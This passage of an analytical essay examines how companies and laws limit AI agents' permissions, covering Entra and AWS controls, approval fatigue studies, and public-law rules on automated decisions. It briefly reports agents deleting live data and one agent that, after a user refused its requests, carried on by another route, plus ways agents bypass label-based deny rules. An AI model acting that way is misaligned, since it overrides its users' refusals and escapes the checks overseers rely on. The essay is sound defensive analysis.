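The agent may also need permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change a company's Microsoft data. It can request a delegated permission, which lets it act for one user within that user's access, or an application permission, which lets it act alone. A user can consent to let it read her mailbox, and an administrator can grant it User.Read.All, which lets it read every user's profile. But Entra blocks administrators from granting it User.ReadWrite.All, which gives full control of all user accounts.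 In the terms of the intersection rule, Microsoft has set one delegable set for every customer, and administrators cannot enlarge it.

Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold includes Exchange Administrator but not User Administrator. A user administrator creates and deletes accounts and resets passwords, so an agent with that role could change who can get into the company's systems. An Exchange administrator runs the company's email, so an agent with that role could disrupt every employee's mail or open a mailbox to the wrong person. Microsoft calls the permitted roles lower-privileged and says that agents can't have control across a whole organisation, but Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator each give control of one service across the whole organisation.

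The list makes more sense as protection for the directory than for everything the directory gives access to. It mostly reserves the power to change who holds other powers. Even by that standard, Customer LockBox Access Approver, whose holder decides whether Microsoft's support engineers may see a customer's data, is an odd entry. The list also treats each role separately. It includes both the role for writing messages to the whole organisation and the role for approving them, and nothing in it prevents one agent from holding both.

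Outside the directory, companies have to make their own rules. Compass Security found no restrictions on the roles agents can hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where even Owner was available. An agent that can't reset a colleague's password could therefore have full control of a live database. Microsoft sensibly advises administrators to assign Azure roles only for the specific resources an agent needs, but this leaves each customer responsible for preventing the kind of deletion that Replit and PocketOS suffered.

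### AWS's label on requests

AWS marks the route a request arrives by. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers the agent a set of tools and passes on its requests. AWS runs several of these servers, one of which can call more than 15,000 AWS operations.

A developer who has permission to read and delete files in S3, AWS's file storage, might ask a coding agent to tidy up. The agent uses her credentials to send AWS's MCP server a request to delete an old report. The server authenticates the request, attaches the label "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" with the value "true" and a second label that identifies the server, and forwards the request to S3. S3 then checks it against the company's policies, which can refer to either label.

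One statement in AWS's example policy allows reading and listing files. A second denies deletion of files, or of the containers that hold them, if the request's label is true. A denial in AWS overrides any permission from another policy, so S3 rejects the agent's request even though the developer's role allows deletion. When she deletes the report herself, her request has no label, so the denial doesn't apply.

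This policy allows only reading. AWS refuses any action that no policy allows, so the developer's permission to delete has to come from another policy.

| Request | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reads a file directly | Absent | Allowed |
| Developer deletes a file directly | Absent | Allowed only if another policy permits deletion |
| Agent reads a file through AWS's server | True | Allowed |
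| Agent deletes a file through AWS's server | True | Denied, whatever other policies permit |
| Agent deletes a file by running a command | Absent | The same as for the developer |

AWS can enforce the other parts of the intersection too. A "permission boundary" sets the most that a role can ever do. A "session policy" can only remove permissions from the temporary credentials for a single tool call. AWS defines the effective permissions as the intersection of the role's own policies with these limits. But a boundary on the developer's role would restrict her as well as the agent. The label solves that problem when both use the same role, which is usually the case with a ready-made coding assistant.

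Rules that depend on a label also have to handle requests without one. Another of AWS's examples is meant to restrict an agent's work on EKS, a service for running applications, to the MCP server built for it. One version denies every request whose server label differs from that server's name. AWS treats a missing label as different, so this version also denies requests that people make directly. A second version, in AWS's longer guide, denies such requests only if they came through an AWS MCP server, so it doesn't affect people's direct requests.

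### Where the marks fail

AWS describes the limitation in the last row of the table. Coding assistants such as Kiro and Claude Code can run commands on the developer's computer. If the agent deletes the report by running a command instead of using the MCP server, the request goes straight to S3 with the developer's credentials and no label, so the rule against deletion doesn't apply. AWS recommends using a role that can't delete anything, which protects the files in both cases, and suggests removing the agent's ability to run commands where its work doesn't require it.

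MCP servers that companies run themselves don't add the label. The company has to change the server's code to tag each session as an agent's, then write policies that check the tag. Callers can't forge AWS's own labels, because AWS attaches them inside its service. With a company's own tag, anyone who can alter the server can make an agent look like a person.

Entra's restrictions apply whichever route is used to grant a permission, but they only work if the list of blocked permissions is complete. In June 2026, Compass Security reported an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most permissions in a large company are harmless, so the ratio matters less than the fact that the 944 included six Graph permissions the testers class as dangerous.

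Some allowed permissions had effects similar to those of blocked ones. Entra blocked Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets a program manage all of a company's applications, but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still permits sensitive changes to them. It also allowed other dangerous permissions that concern the assignment of privileged roles and groups. Similarly, Entra refused to give an agent a role for administering groups but accepted the Windows 365 Administrator role, which can manage security groups.

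Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who can control the agents. AI Administrator was one of the roles that could make every tested change to a blueprint, including to its credentials and owners. That role is on Microsoft's list for agents. The tests don't establish whether an agent with the role could make the same changes as a person, which a company would want to know before giving an agent the role.

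Reviewers may also miss permissions that an agent already has. An agent can inherit a permission if its blueprint allows it and an administrator has consented to the permission for the blueprint's account in that company. Inherited permissions don't appear in a list of the agent's own permissions, so a reviewer has to inspect the blueprint and the consents to work out what the agent can do.

One company ran these tests on a new product, and Microsoft says its lists will change. A corrected list would still have the same weakness, because Entra compares names rather than the effects the company cares about.

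### Permissions that are dangerous together

A more exact requirement is that no combination of delegable permissions may produce a reserved effect. Let *S* be a set of permissions, Eff(*S*) everything that someone could bring about by using them in any order, and *R* the set of reserved effects. Then the requirement is

Eff(*S*) ∩ *R* = ∅

for every set *S* of delegable permissions that one agent, or several agents able to influence one another, could hold. The symbol ∅ means that nothing is left over.

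Suppose a company allows only people, not agents, to disclose its salaries. A reviewer might separately approve permission to read the payroll and permission to write to outsiders, but an agent with both can disclose every salary.

The 944 permissions that Entra allowed form 445,096 pairs, too many to check by hand, and there are also combinations of three or more. Software can't fully solve the problem either. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who found that deciding whether a party can ever acquire a given right is generally difficult unless the designers restrict how the system can change. A company therefore needs either a simpler system or an approximate check that errs on the side of caution.

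Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a check of the second kind. It starts with a tree of the company's divisions, departments and resources, and measures how far apart two actions are. If the smallest unit that contains both resources is *k* levels below the top, the distance is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*k* + 1),

where *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering are both part of operations, one level down. Two highly sensitive resources with an *F* of 1.75, one in each department, are therefore 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart. Two such resources in the same small finance team are only about 0.014 apart.

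The method then considers pairs of agents whose permissions span at least a distance that the company has chosen. It draws an arrow from one agent to the other if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Parisel looks for agents that can influence another agent whose access they also approve, agents that can influence whichever agent approves their access, and agents whose reach joins areas that the company wants to keep apart.

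The second pattern is easy to overlook because neither agent involved has an unusual permission. In the example, one agent writes market-risk reports and puts evidence in a review queue. Another reads the queue and decides whether to unlock a release for the first. The first agent therefore supplies the evidence for the decision on its own release. An accounts department would have the same problem if one agent entered invoices and also wrote the notes that a second agent relied on to approve them.

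Parisel also limits how far apart one agent's permissions can be. In the example, an agent writes audit evidence in one division and reads legal records in another. These permissions are 0.875 apart and the limit is 0.5, so the agent fails the check even though it influences no other agent.

The method has not been tested empirically, and its results depend on a map that people must draw and keep up to date. Because it counts every possible influence, it will flag combinations that no agent ever uses. It can also miss simple dangers, because two actions on the same resource are at distance zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. The distance shows how widely an agent's power extends but little about how much harm each action does, so a company would still have to score harm separately.

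### Working out permissions for each task

An agent that never receives a permission can't combine it with another, which is a reason to make *T*, the set of permissions the task needs, as small as possible. Companies have rarely managed this for people, but an agent's task arrives as text, and software can read it and choose the permissions before the work begins. South and colleagues proposed something similar but left its reliability to future research.

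*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested this approach on 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the least access it required. The test divided 15 permissions into three classes of risk, weighted 3, 2 and 1. An agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

Three layers limited the agent's permissions. A ceiling for each department removed permissions that its staff never need. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, then predicted which permissions a task needed. Three rules prohibited risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email, except in departments whose work requires them. Noyan measured the results on the remaining 100 tasks.

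| Limits on the agent | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and combination rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure is relative to an agent that has every permission, which few companies would intend. For an agent already limited by a department ceiling, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. However, the measure also gives credit for removing permissions that the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points only because it removed permissions that two tasks needed.

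The figures in the last column are therefore as important as the reduction. Almost a quarter of the tasks would have stopped or needed someone to grant more access. Noyan decided before the experiment that, for practical use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) should be at least 90%. No classifier setting met both criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed but gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same setting.

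Better classifiers may not help much, because some of the permissions were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. It covered both harmless and confidential tables, so no classifier could grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan proposes splitting it by how sensitive the data is.

The combination rules had no effect when the classifier worked, because it never granted a prohibited pair of permissions. To test what the rules would do if the classifier failed, Noyan applied them to the department ceilings alone. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The rules were based on what the agent was allowed to do, and a department's ceiling often includes both permissions in a prohibited pair. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both.

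A system could instead wait until the agent has used one permission and then block the other. For example, an agent that has read the payroll would lose access to external email for the rest of the task. This comes closer to preventing the reserved effect, though Noyan designed this version but did not test it.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to attack. The classifier reads the task description, so someone who can alter the description can make it grant too many permissions. It also doesn't distinguish reserved privileges from others. If the task is to change a supplier's bank details, a perfect classifier would grant exactly that permission, and only a separate set of delegable permissions that excludes it would prevent the grant.

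### NIST's identity project

Microsoft, AWS and the research prototypes each record these limits differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on how companies could apply common standards to agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to handle delegation, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

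NIST planned to begin with agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. It was considering standards including OAuth and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies in a single graph and has delegation built in. It planned to finish with a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratories.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used them to describe common mistakes, such as shared passwords, long-lived credentials and broad roles. It recommended existing remedies and pointed to newer specifications, including Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens. The first can describe a permission in more detail than an ordinary OAuth scope, and the second is meant to narrow authority as one program passes work to another. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines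 on protecting tokens from misuse, one of the documents the project intends to apply.

On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should be unable to alter the log of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, which is the purpose of a delegable set. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten.

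The project had not produced its practice guide by then. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and invites further comments with no deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use in place of "AI".) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme for a conference session on 10 November, still described the demonstration as planned.

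## Does a person's approval make a sensitive privilege safe to delegate?

The accounts manager classed writing off debts and sending payments to the bank as "delegable with an approval step". The agent does the tedious part and the finance manager approves it, but the log looks the same whether she studied a batch of payments or clicked "approve" without checking it. The arrangement may therefore give her less control than it appears to.

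### Making a decision or confirming one

A manager who signs a letter her assistant drafted still exercises her authority if she would have sent a bad one back. The same test applies when she approves an agent's proposal: her approval is a safeguard only if the outcome would have been different had the proposal been wrong. If she approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent effectively holds the privilege.

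Whether she can pass this test depends partly on what the request shows her. The PocketOS agent mistook live data for test data, and a person reading a request to "delete volume 7f3a" could easily have made the same mistake. She would need to know that the volume held live customer records and the only backups. The storage system should supply those facts, because the agent's description would repeat its mistake. The system must also carry out exactly what she approved, not a later version of the request.

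She needs time as well, since nobody can check 80 payments in three minutes. She also has to be able to refuse without causing problems for herself or others. If a refusal means that staff get their wages late, or that she has to redo the agent's work that evening, she has a reason to approve a batch she doubts. She has to know enough to judge, which for a write-off means knowing the customer. Some laws require human review of certain decisions, but a review that doesn't meet these conditions adds little protection, even if it satisfies the law.

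Many people seem to want to hand over the work but keep the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Respondents wanted an AI to do the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 ratings, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. The researchers distinguish execution (how much of the work the AI does) from collaboration, leadership and authority (the power to approve or override). One participant was willing to delegate execution but not authority, and wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

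The survey's statistics support the distinction. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the amount of human collaboration respondents thought a task required had almost no relation to how much of the task they wanted automated. The survey is less clear about how many people insist on the final say. Wheeler and colleagues call this a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly kept review, approval or a veto for the person. The question asked how the AI should do the task, so other respondents may have taken a veto for granted. All the scenarios were hypothetical, so no respondent actually had to approve anything.

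### How people respond to repeated requests

Programmers who use coding agents have to approve actions, often many times an hour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when the stakes are higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain more privileges.

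One-third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. A different interviewee refused several requests while fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Refusing a request achieves little if the agent treats the refusal as something to get around.

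Many of these practitioners in effect withhold the most sensitive permissions instead of relying on their own vigilance to judge each request. In the sample, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator powers over the computer, but only 23% rule out deletion. The researchers found these volunteers largely through contacts and social media, and people tend to overestimate how carefully they read.

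Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. These high rates suggest that people approve requests carelessly but don't prove it, since Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Giving people requests they ought to refuse is a more informative test. The company blog Hyrax reports that in one such test by Anthropic, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users respond by turning off all requests, so a system that requests approval too often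 can leave them less protected than one that does so only for serious matters. Anthropic was arguing for fewer requests when it published the 13.6% figure, but the decline over a session fits what the interviewees described.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of deciding, perhaps they should decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 US residents who do not work in software. Yan preregistered the study by publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data.

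Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged for a person to review. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

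| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

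The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and a rule allowed the other 15. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have seemed prudent.

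Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. A person offered a lounge pass may decide she wants it, and 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant make a fairly harmless phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulation. They received 56 requests for actions similar to ones for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Yan can't determine whether they had reconsidered or were approving requests without thinking.

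The experiment also doesn't explain why rule-writers approved more often. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much the system blocked. Some rule-writers joined in a later round of recruitment without random assignment, though the gap was slightly larger among the 16 who joined in the original round. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. People might take longer when their own bank accounts are involved, or they might take less time after a month of requests.

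Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to someone the user has already approved but asking before messaging a new recipient. A narrow rule can settle most cases in advance because it doesn't have to cover every action called "sending".

### Two hundred emails

An invented example shows what a person has to do under each method. A heating company has to postpone 200 boiler inspections and wants an agent to email each customer a new date and a £20 voucher. The customer service manager has permission to send such emails and must keep control of them.

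If she approves each email, she makes 200 decisions. At eight seconds each, the pace in Yan's experiment, they take 27 minutes. If she spends 30 seconds comparing each date with the schedule, they take an hour and 40 minutes.

If she approves the batch, she makes one decision. The software shows her the wording, the names, the number of recipients, the total value of the vouchers, and 20 randomly chosen emails to read in full.

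If she approves a rule in advance, she makes one decision before the agent writes anything. The rule lets the software send an email if the address and date match the company's records, the wording matches a template she has read, and the customer has not already had one. The software sends her any email that fails a check. If six fail, she makes seven decisions in all, counting her approval of the rule.

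| Error | Approve each email | Approve the batch | Approve a rule in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email gives the wrong date | Caught if she checks the schedule | 10% chance that she reads that email | Caught, because software checks every date |
| The wording offers £200 instead of £20 | Probably caught at the first email | Probably caught, since the total is £40,000 | Caught only if she notices it in the template |
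| Forty customers had no inspection booked | Probably missed, since each email looks normal | Caught if she expected 160 emails | Caught only if the rule requires a booking |
| A customer has died, and his family has telephoned her | Caught if she recognises the name | Caught if she reads the names | Missed |
| A hidden instruction adds another customer's details to one email | Caught if she reads to the end | 10% chance that she reads that email | Caught, because the wording doesn't match |

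Approving each email depends the most on her attention, although it looks the most thorough. Suppose ten of the 200 emails, spread evenly, contain mistakes. If she noticed them at the rates in Anthropic's test, 17% for the first 50 and 5% after that, she would catch fewer than one of the ten on average. Emails are easier to read than commands, so she may do better, but she would have to do far better to justify the time.

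With the batch, there is a 66% chance that her sample of 20 includes at least one of the ten faulty emails. If she notices it, she can stop all 200. If she approves emails one at a time and spots a mistake in the thirtieth, the first 29 have already been sent.

Some evidence suggests that people examine a whole plan more critically than its steps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but approve 97% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. But a developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% does not measure how many mistakes developers catch.

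The company would do best to combine the rule with the batch. Software would check every email, and the manager would then review the wording, the totals, the list of names and the six exceptions. Each of these decisions uses information that she has and the software lacks. A short delay before sending would also help. Yan proposes a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, and holding the emails for ten minutes would make them reversible for that long.

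### The case for letting software decide

Supporters of automatic permission decisions go further and would remove most requests. They argue that constant requests train people to accept, so each routine request makes people more likely to approve the next dangerous one. Anthropic acted on this argument in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a classifier screens commands and handles most of the approvals. Hyrax reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and that its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

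Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large enough to remain even if the assessment was considerably biased. The argument is strong for large numbers of routine commands, but it doesn't show that people will be careful with the few requests that remain. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven excessive actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. Participants were not noticeably stricter when they had ten requests to consider instead of 18. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped every excessive action, along with three actions that the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

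Another approach is to predict what the user would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied requests to share personal data, not to take actions. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by each answering 20 questions about which data it could share with which tools. Five questions included data that the task didn't require. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time.

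The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. A language model uses a person's earlier choices and facts such as their age and attitude to privacy, while a recommendation method, like those that suggest films, uses the choices of similar people. On 7,563 choices by 181 participants, the predictor was right 85.1% of the time. A program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that participants refused, and refused 14.8% of those they allowed. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 26% of requests, so a person would have to decide the rest.

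These figures probably overstate how well the predictor works. Wu and colleagues tested it only on firm answers, "always share" and "never share", and left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. It also learns to copy users' choices, including their oversharing. Training a predictor on everyday clicks would add another problem, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. If people accept 97% of requests, a predictor trained on their clicks could become very accurate by accepting nearly everything.

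### Rare and serious actions

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor stops rare, disastrous actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests in a year, and its user would refuse ten of them if she thought about it. A program that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate and would let all ten through. At the error rates in the study by Wu and colleagues, the predictor would let through only one or two, but it would also wrongly refuse about 1,480 harmless requests. If the user reviewed every refusal, only about one in 175 would be correct, and she would soon be approving the requests without thinking, as she did before.

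If a check misses a share *q* of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* such requests gets through is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Check | Share missed | One dangerous request | Five | Ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human testers, Anthropic's test | 86.4% | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Predictor, data sharing | 15.2% | 15% | 56% | 81% |
| Classifier, Anthropic's test | 11.0% | 11% | 44% | 69% |

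The rows measure different things, and sharing data against a user's wishes may be much less serious than running a dangerous command. Misses are also likely to be linked, for the same reasons that the refund agent's errors were.

Errors also vary with the kind of request. For payment details, the predictor was right only 59% of the time, but it erred mainly by refusing too often, turning down 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. Those refusals are acceptable if the user can easily overrule them. For employment details and travel history, it granted 28.6% of the requests that users would have refused, and nobody can take back data once another company has it.

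Adding a second human approver, which AWS normally requires but did not have in the Kiro case, would still let most dangerous requests through if both people are tired. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch about 25%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. The company would gain more by giving one reviewer fewer requests, better information and the freedom to refuse. If even one wrong approval in ten years would be too many, the company should reserve the privilege for people or make the action reversible, since no check in the table comes close to meeting that standard.

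For less drastic actions, a company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting false requests that they should refuse, with a safeguard that blocks any they approve. If a reviewer refuses 30 such requests in a row, the company can be about 95% confident that she catches at least nine in ten. The false requests have to resemble real ones and arrive at ordinary times, including late on a Friday when payments are due.

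## Which decisions does the law reserve to people?

A company that lets an agent approve invoices is mostly risking its own money. A public authority can stop a person's benefits, refuse her a visa or fine her, and she can't go to a competitor. Long before anyone built agents on language models, legislators therefore had to decide which official powers a machine may exercise.

German authorities automated routine tax, welfare and personnel work in the 1960s, according to *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 included exceptions for decisions that officials issued with the help of automatic devices. Some scholars count a traffic light as a fully automated official act because it orders drivers to stop without an official's involvement. People accept this for traffic lights, so the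 difficulty is to say how decisions about benefits or visas differ.

### Discretion in German law

Since 2017, section 35a of the German Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. For example, the police may tow a badly parked car, but they don't have to. A margin of appreciation is freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay. Courts review that judgement only lightly.

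Broadcasting fee notices meet both conditions. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) lets regional broadcasters automate them where there is nothing to weigh. Vehicle registration is the other main example, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find few more in practice. Because the first condition requires legal permission, an authority can't choose for itself which of its powers to automate. Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have copied the section setting out these conditions into their own law.

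Whether an official has legal discretion does not reliably show whether a program can make the decision. A statute may require an official to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Legally she has no discretion, since a court can check whether she got the answer right, but no simple program can weigh the interests. Conversely, a statute may give an official discretion even though only one choice would be lawful in a particular case. Some scholars think an authority may automate the decision in that case.

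Tax and social law are more permissive. They let authorities automate a decision unless the individual case gives a reason to have an official handle it. Tax offices use software with secret criteria to pick out unusual returns, and officials check others at random. Taxpayers can also ask for an official in a special field on the return. Bavaria went further in 2022 and dropped both conditions of section 35a from its own law. Bavarian law requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person whose contact details are easy to find.

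An authority that breaks section 35a may face few consequences. Scholars generally regard the resulting decision as unlawful but valid until someone challenges it, and a court may disregard the error as a defect of form. If a machine made a decision that required discretion, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void.

### Individual consideration in Finland

Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003), an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Parliament approved these general rules on automated decisions in February 2023. They took effect that May, and authorities had 18 months to adapt existing systems, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma.

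The second possibility lets an authority divide a decision. An official could judge whether an applicant's illness prevents her from working, and software could then calculate her allowance and issue the decision. German law has no equally clear way to do this, since section 35a applies to a decision as a whole. Asylum applications involve individual examination throughout, so when the Finnish government proposed automating some immigration decisions in 2022, it left asylum with officials, as IEU Monitoring reported.

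The software must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. A language model that reads each file and produces its own assessment would fit this requirement poorly. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, doesn't use AI that learns for automated decisions.

Finnish law is also stricter about refusals than about approvals. If a decision goes against someone, she must be able to ask the authority to correct it free of charge, and software may not decide that request. The authority doesn't have to offer this when it grants an application that affects nobody else. Since January 2024, a special law has allowed Finnish Customs to use software to grant such requests, but a customs official must decide any rejection.

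These safeguards don't apply when software drafts a decision and a person finalises it. At the Finnish patent and registration office (PRH), a system sometimes prepares a draft that an officer verifies and finalises, and this counts as the officer's decision however little she changes. Because people often approve what a machine drafts, some applicants could get a refusal that is just as automatic as one the system issues alone, but have no right to be told that it was automatic.

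Austria has the opposite default. A human being must approve each official decision, which rules out full automation, according to notes on a 2026 draft law published by the parliament, Parlament Österreich. The government's bill would allow fully automated written decisions. The chancellery, the Bundeskanzleramt, argues that this would free officials for work that requires legal assessment and personal responsibility. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, accepts automation for low-risk mass procedures with clear rules. But it objects that the bill takes too little account of how differently language models work. It also objects that ministries and other senior authorities could decide by ordinance which areas to automate, and that the bill doesn't exclude matters that affect fundamental rights.

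### Severity and reversibility in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is an internal government policy rather than a statute, but it binds most federal departments. It grades a decision by how it could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and the environment. Level I effects are minor, brief and reversible, Level II effects are moderate and probably reversible, Level III effects are serious and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are very serious and irreversible.

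Software may make the decision alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part during the process and a person must make the final decision. The directive also applies to systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by having someone simply approve the software's output.

A department finds a system's level by answering a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce an impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and Level III begins just above 50%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and testing, gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. A system that scores 55% could therefore drop to Level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. A safeguard such as better testing is a weak reason to remove the person from a decision serious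 enough to need one, because it makes errors less likely but no easier to reverse.

### Australia and the letter that decided nothing

Some Australian statutes let a computer make decisions in an official's name. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the responsible department may arrange for computer programs under their control to make decisions, and the law treats each one as the department head's own. The Migration Act has a similar clause for the immigration minister. This makes an official formally responsible for every automated decision, even if they don't know the case exists, and gives the affected person a decision to appeal against.

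In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a court had to determine whether a decision had been made at all. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office a large debt with interest. An officer entered information into a system that produced a standard letter, which invited him to settle by paying about A$839,000 and described the sum as including interest. He paid. The tax office then told him he still owed most of the interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

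Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. The letter was an outward sign, but the officer hadn't considered whether to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to decisions made without human mental processes, which were rapidly becoming ordinary, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

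The majority's approach protects an authority from being held to what its software writes, because the recipient of a letter that contains no decision can't enforce it. An agent that answers claimants' emails could create the same problem every day, for example by telling someone that her payments will continue when no official has looked at her file. Attribution clauses like section 6A avoid this, but only for the powers they cover and for programs the official has arranged to use.

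### Private companies and the meaning of "solely"

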